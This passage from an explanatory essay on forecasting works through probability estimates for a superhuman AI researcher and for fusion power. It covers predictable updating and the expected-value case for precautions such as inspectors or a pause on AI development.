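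His comparison covers only a few months and uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. So Naam and METR could both be right, because AI may be improving twice as fast at tidy problems in one company while it improves slowly at untidy ones in another. But a superhuman researcher has to handle untidy problems, so Ana should move towards Ben's view if comparable figures from Anthropic showed the same lag. Ben should move towards hers if they showed AI completing months of ordinary research without help. Neither should change their view much because of higher benchmark scores alone.

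### The same steps for fusion

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a fusion plant that the American company Helion planned to have running by 2028. This forecast is easier to define than Kokotajlo's because an electricity meter will show whether it has come true.

The case that fusion is feasible is very strong because the physics is well understood, so a reader might give a 90 per cent chance that somebody will eventually sell fusion electricity. People's doubt comes from a real base rate, seventy years of missed dates, and should affect the forecast date rather than that probability.

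The invented class used earlier, machines based on an effect seen only in a laboratory, is suitable here. For a five-year forecast made in 2023, it gives 5 per cent by 2028, 15 per cent by 2033 and 35 per cent by 2043. No measured trend leads to a date for a working plant. Physicists can track how close a plasma comes to the conditions a reactor needs, but even with a good plasma, the problems of durable materials, fuel and cost remain. Ana should therefore trust the company's date much less than she trusts Kokotajlo's. If the company's date implies an even chance by 2028, Ana arrives at about 19 per cent by giving it 30 per cent of the weight, and Ben arrives at about 10 per cent by giving it 10 per cent.

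Fusion is more certain to be possible than a superhuman AI researcher, but less likely to arrive on schedule. Each new fusion plant takes years to build however well the last one worked, so fusion could arrive much later than forecast but not much earlier. AI could arrive earlier if it speeds up AI research. A working fusion plant would also have to compete with solar panels that keep getting cheaper, so it would probably change the world slowly.

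### When the number and the gut disagree

Ana has written down 38 per cent but doesn't feel it, and she still plans for 2030 as if nothing will happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He noticed that many people became much more worried about catastrophe each time a company released an impressive AI system. That makes sense if the system surprised them. But someone who already expects much better systems, and knows they will alarm her when she sees them, should be more worried now.

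This rests on the rule of probability that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that by next summer he will see AI finish research projects alone, and that he would then raise his estimate to 55 per cent. To justify an estimate of 28 per cent today, he has to expect it to fall to 10 per cent if he doesn't see this, because 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 10 = 28. If he knows that it would stay at 28 in that case, his estimate should already be about 39. For the same reason, someone who gives a claim 1 per cent should think there is at most a 2 per cent chance that she will ever give it 50.

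One objection is that the future alarm may be the mistake. A fluent machine in the room is vivid, and that might push Ben's estimate too high, since Carroll's students raised their estimates merely because they had imagined an event. The rule shows only that Ben's present and future estimates are inconsistent, not whether he should raise the first or distrust the second. A second objection is that a well-calibrated person can often predict which way her estimate will move next. If she is waiting for a rare event, her estimate should fall slightly on most days and jump on the few days when there is news.

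The reaction to METR's report is a good test case. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to update and should have changed their views months before. He has a point, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before the report, and one of 1.7 before METR gave its figure of 1.9. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. But readers had reason to discount a company's claims about itself, and METR added outside confirmation and a judgment about how much AI was responsible. Readers who had given Anthropic's figures no weight were therefore correcting a mistake, but the report gave new evidence to those who had given them half weight. thezvi himself puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that others are overreacting.

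The forecasters also rely on gut feeling. In one comparison by AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that, outside the model's inputs, his biggest difference from Kokotajlo was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents would be good enough. Usefully, they publish both the model's result and their changes to it, and Ana can do the same. If her gut feeling is 5 per cent, she should try to name the reason. If her number left something out, such as Naam's data, she should add it. If her reason is only that next year will probably resemble this one, the reference class already covers that, and she should keep the 38.

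She can also ask whether she would spend $20 on a ticket that pays $100 if a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027. At her estimate of 38 per cent, the expected payout is $38, so the ticket is a bargain. If she wouldn't buy it, either she doesn't yet believe her estimate or she expects money to matter less in that world, which is a good reason not to buy.

### Acting on a doubtful forecast

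Preparing for superhuman AI doesn't require believing that it is likely. In 2026 the philosopher Richard Chappell argued that we can't be confident superintelligence is more than a decade away, and that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 per cent chance of it within five years. He thinks even a 1 per cent chance of building something within a decade that humanity might not survive is a credible risk that deserves urgent investigation and some investment in precautions.

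One critic answered that the chance in any particular decade is far below 1 per cent without specific evidence, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. Another asked whether everyone must give Hinduism at least a 1 per cent chance of being true because many intelligent people are among its more than a billion believers. The worry is that "you can't rule it out" could be used to defend any alarming claim.

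The best reply is that the 1 per cent needs its own evidence. Superintelligence breaks no known law of nature, some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it, and outsiders have measured their progress. Most alarming claims have none of this support. Even a skeptic might give superintelligence a 25 per cent chance in the next hundred years, which is 2.5 per cent per decade if spread evenly. Cutting the first decade's share to a fifth still leaves 0.5 per cent. In 1843, Ada Lovelace could have given rapid progress in computing a small chance and still expected, correctly, that an obstacle would stop it.

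A probability also doesn't determine what to do. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability × share of the loss it prevents × size of the loss

is greater than that cost. Suppose a government could spend $50 million on inspectors who would prevent 1 per cent of a $100 billion loss if a superhuman researcher arrived next year. They would save $1 billion in that case, so the money is well spent if the probability is above 5 per cent. Ana and Ben should both approve it, and somebody at 1 per cent should refuse.

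If the loss were a hundred times larger, the threshold would fall to 0.05 per cent, and almost everybody should approve the precaution. The argument can therefore justify any precaution, because an alarmist can always name a larger loss. He should have to support that figure as well, along with the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent, which people tend to leave out. A precaution can also do harm. Inspectors cost little and a government can dismiss them, but a pause that only careful companies observed might let careless ones take the lead.

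Even for expensive measures, the gap between the two judges may matter less than it seems. Suppose a pause would cost $200 billion and prevent a fifth of the loss. If the loss would be $2 trillion, the pause is worthwhile only at probabilities above 50 per cent, so both judges should oppose it. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and both should support it. Ana and Ben would do better to argue about the size of the loss and whether a pause would work than about whether 28 or 38 per cent is right.
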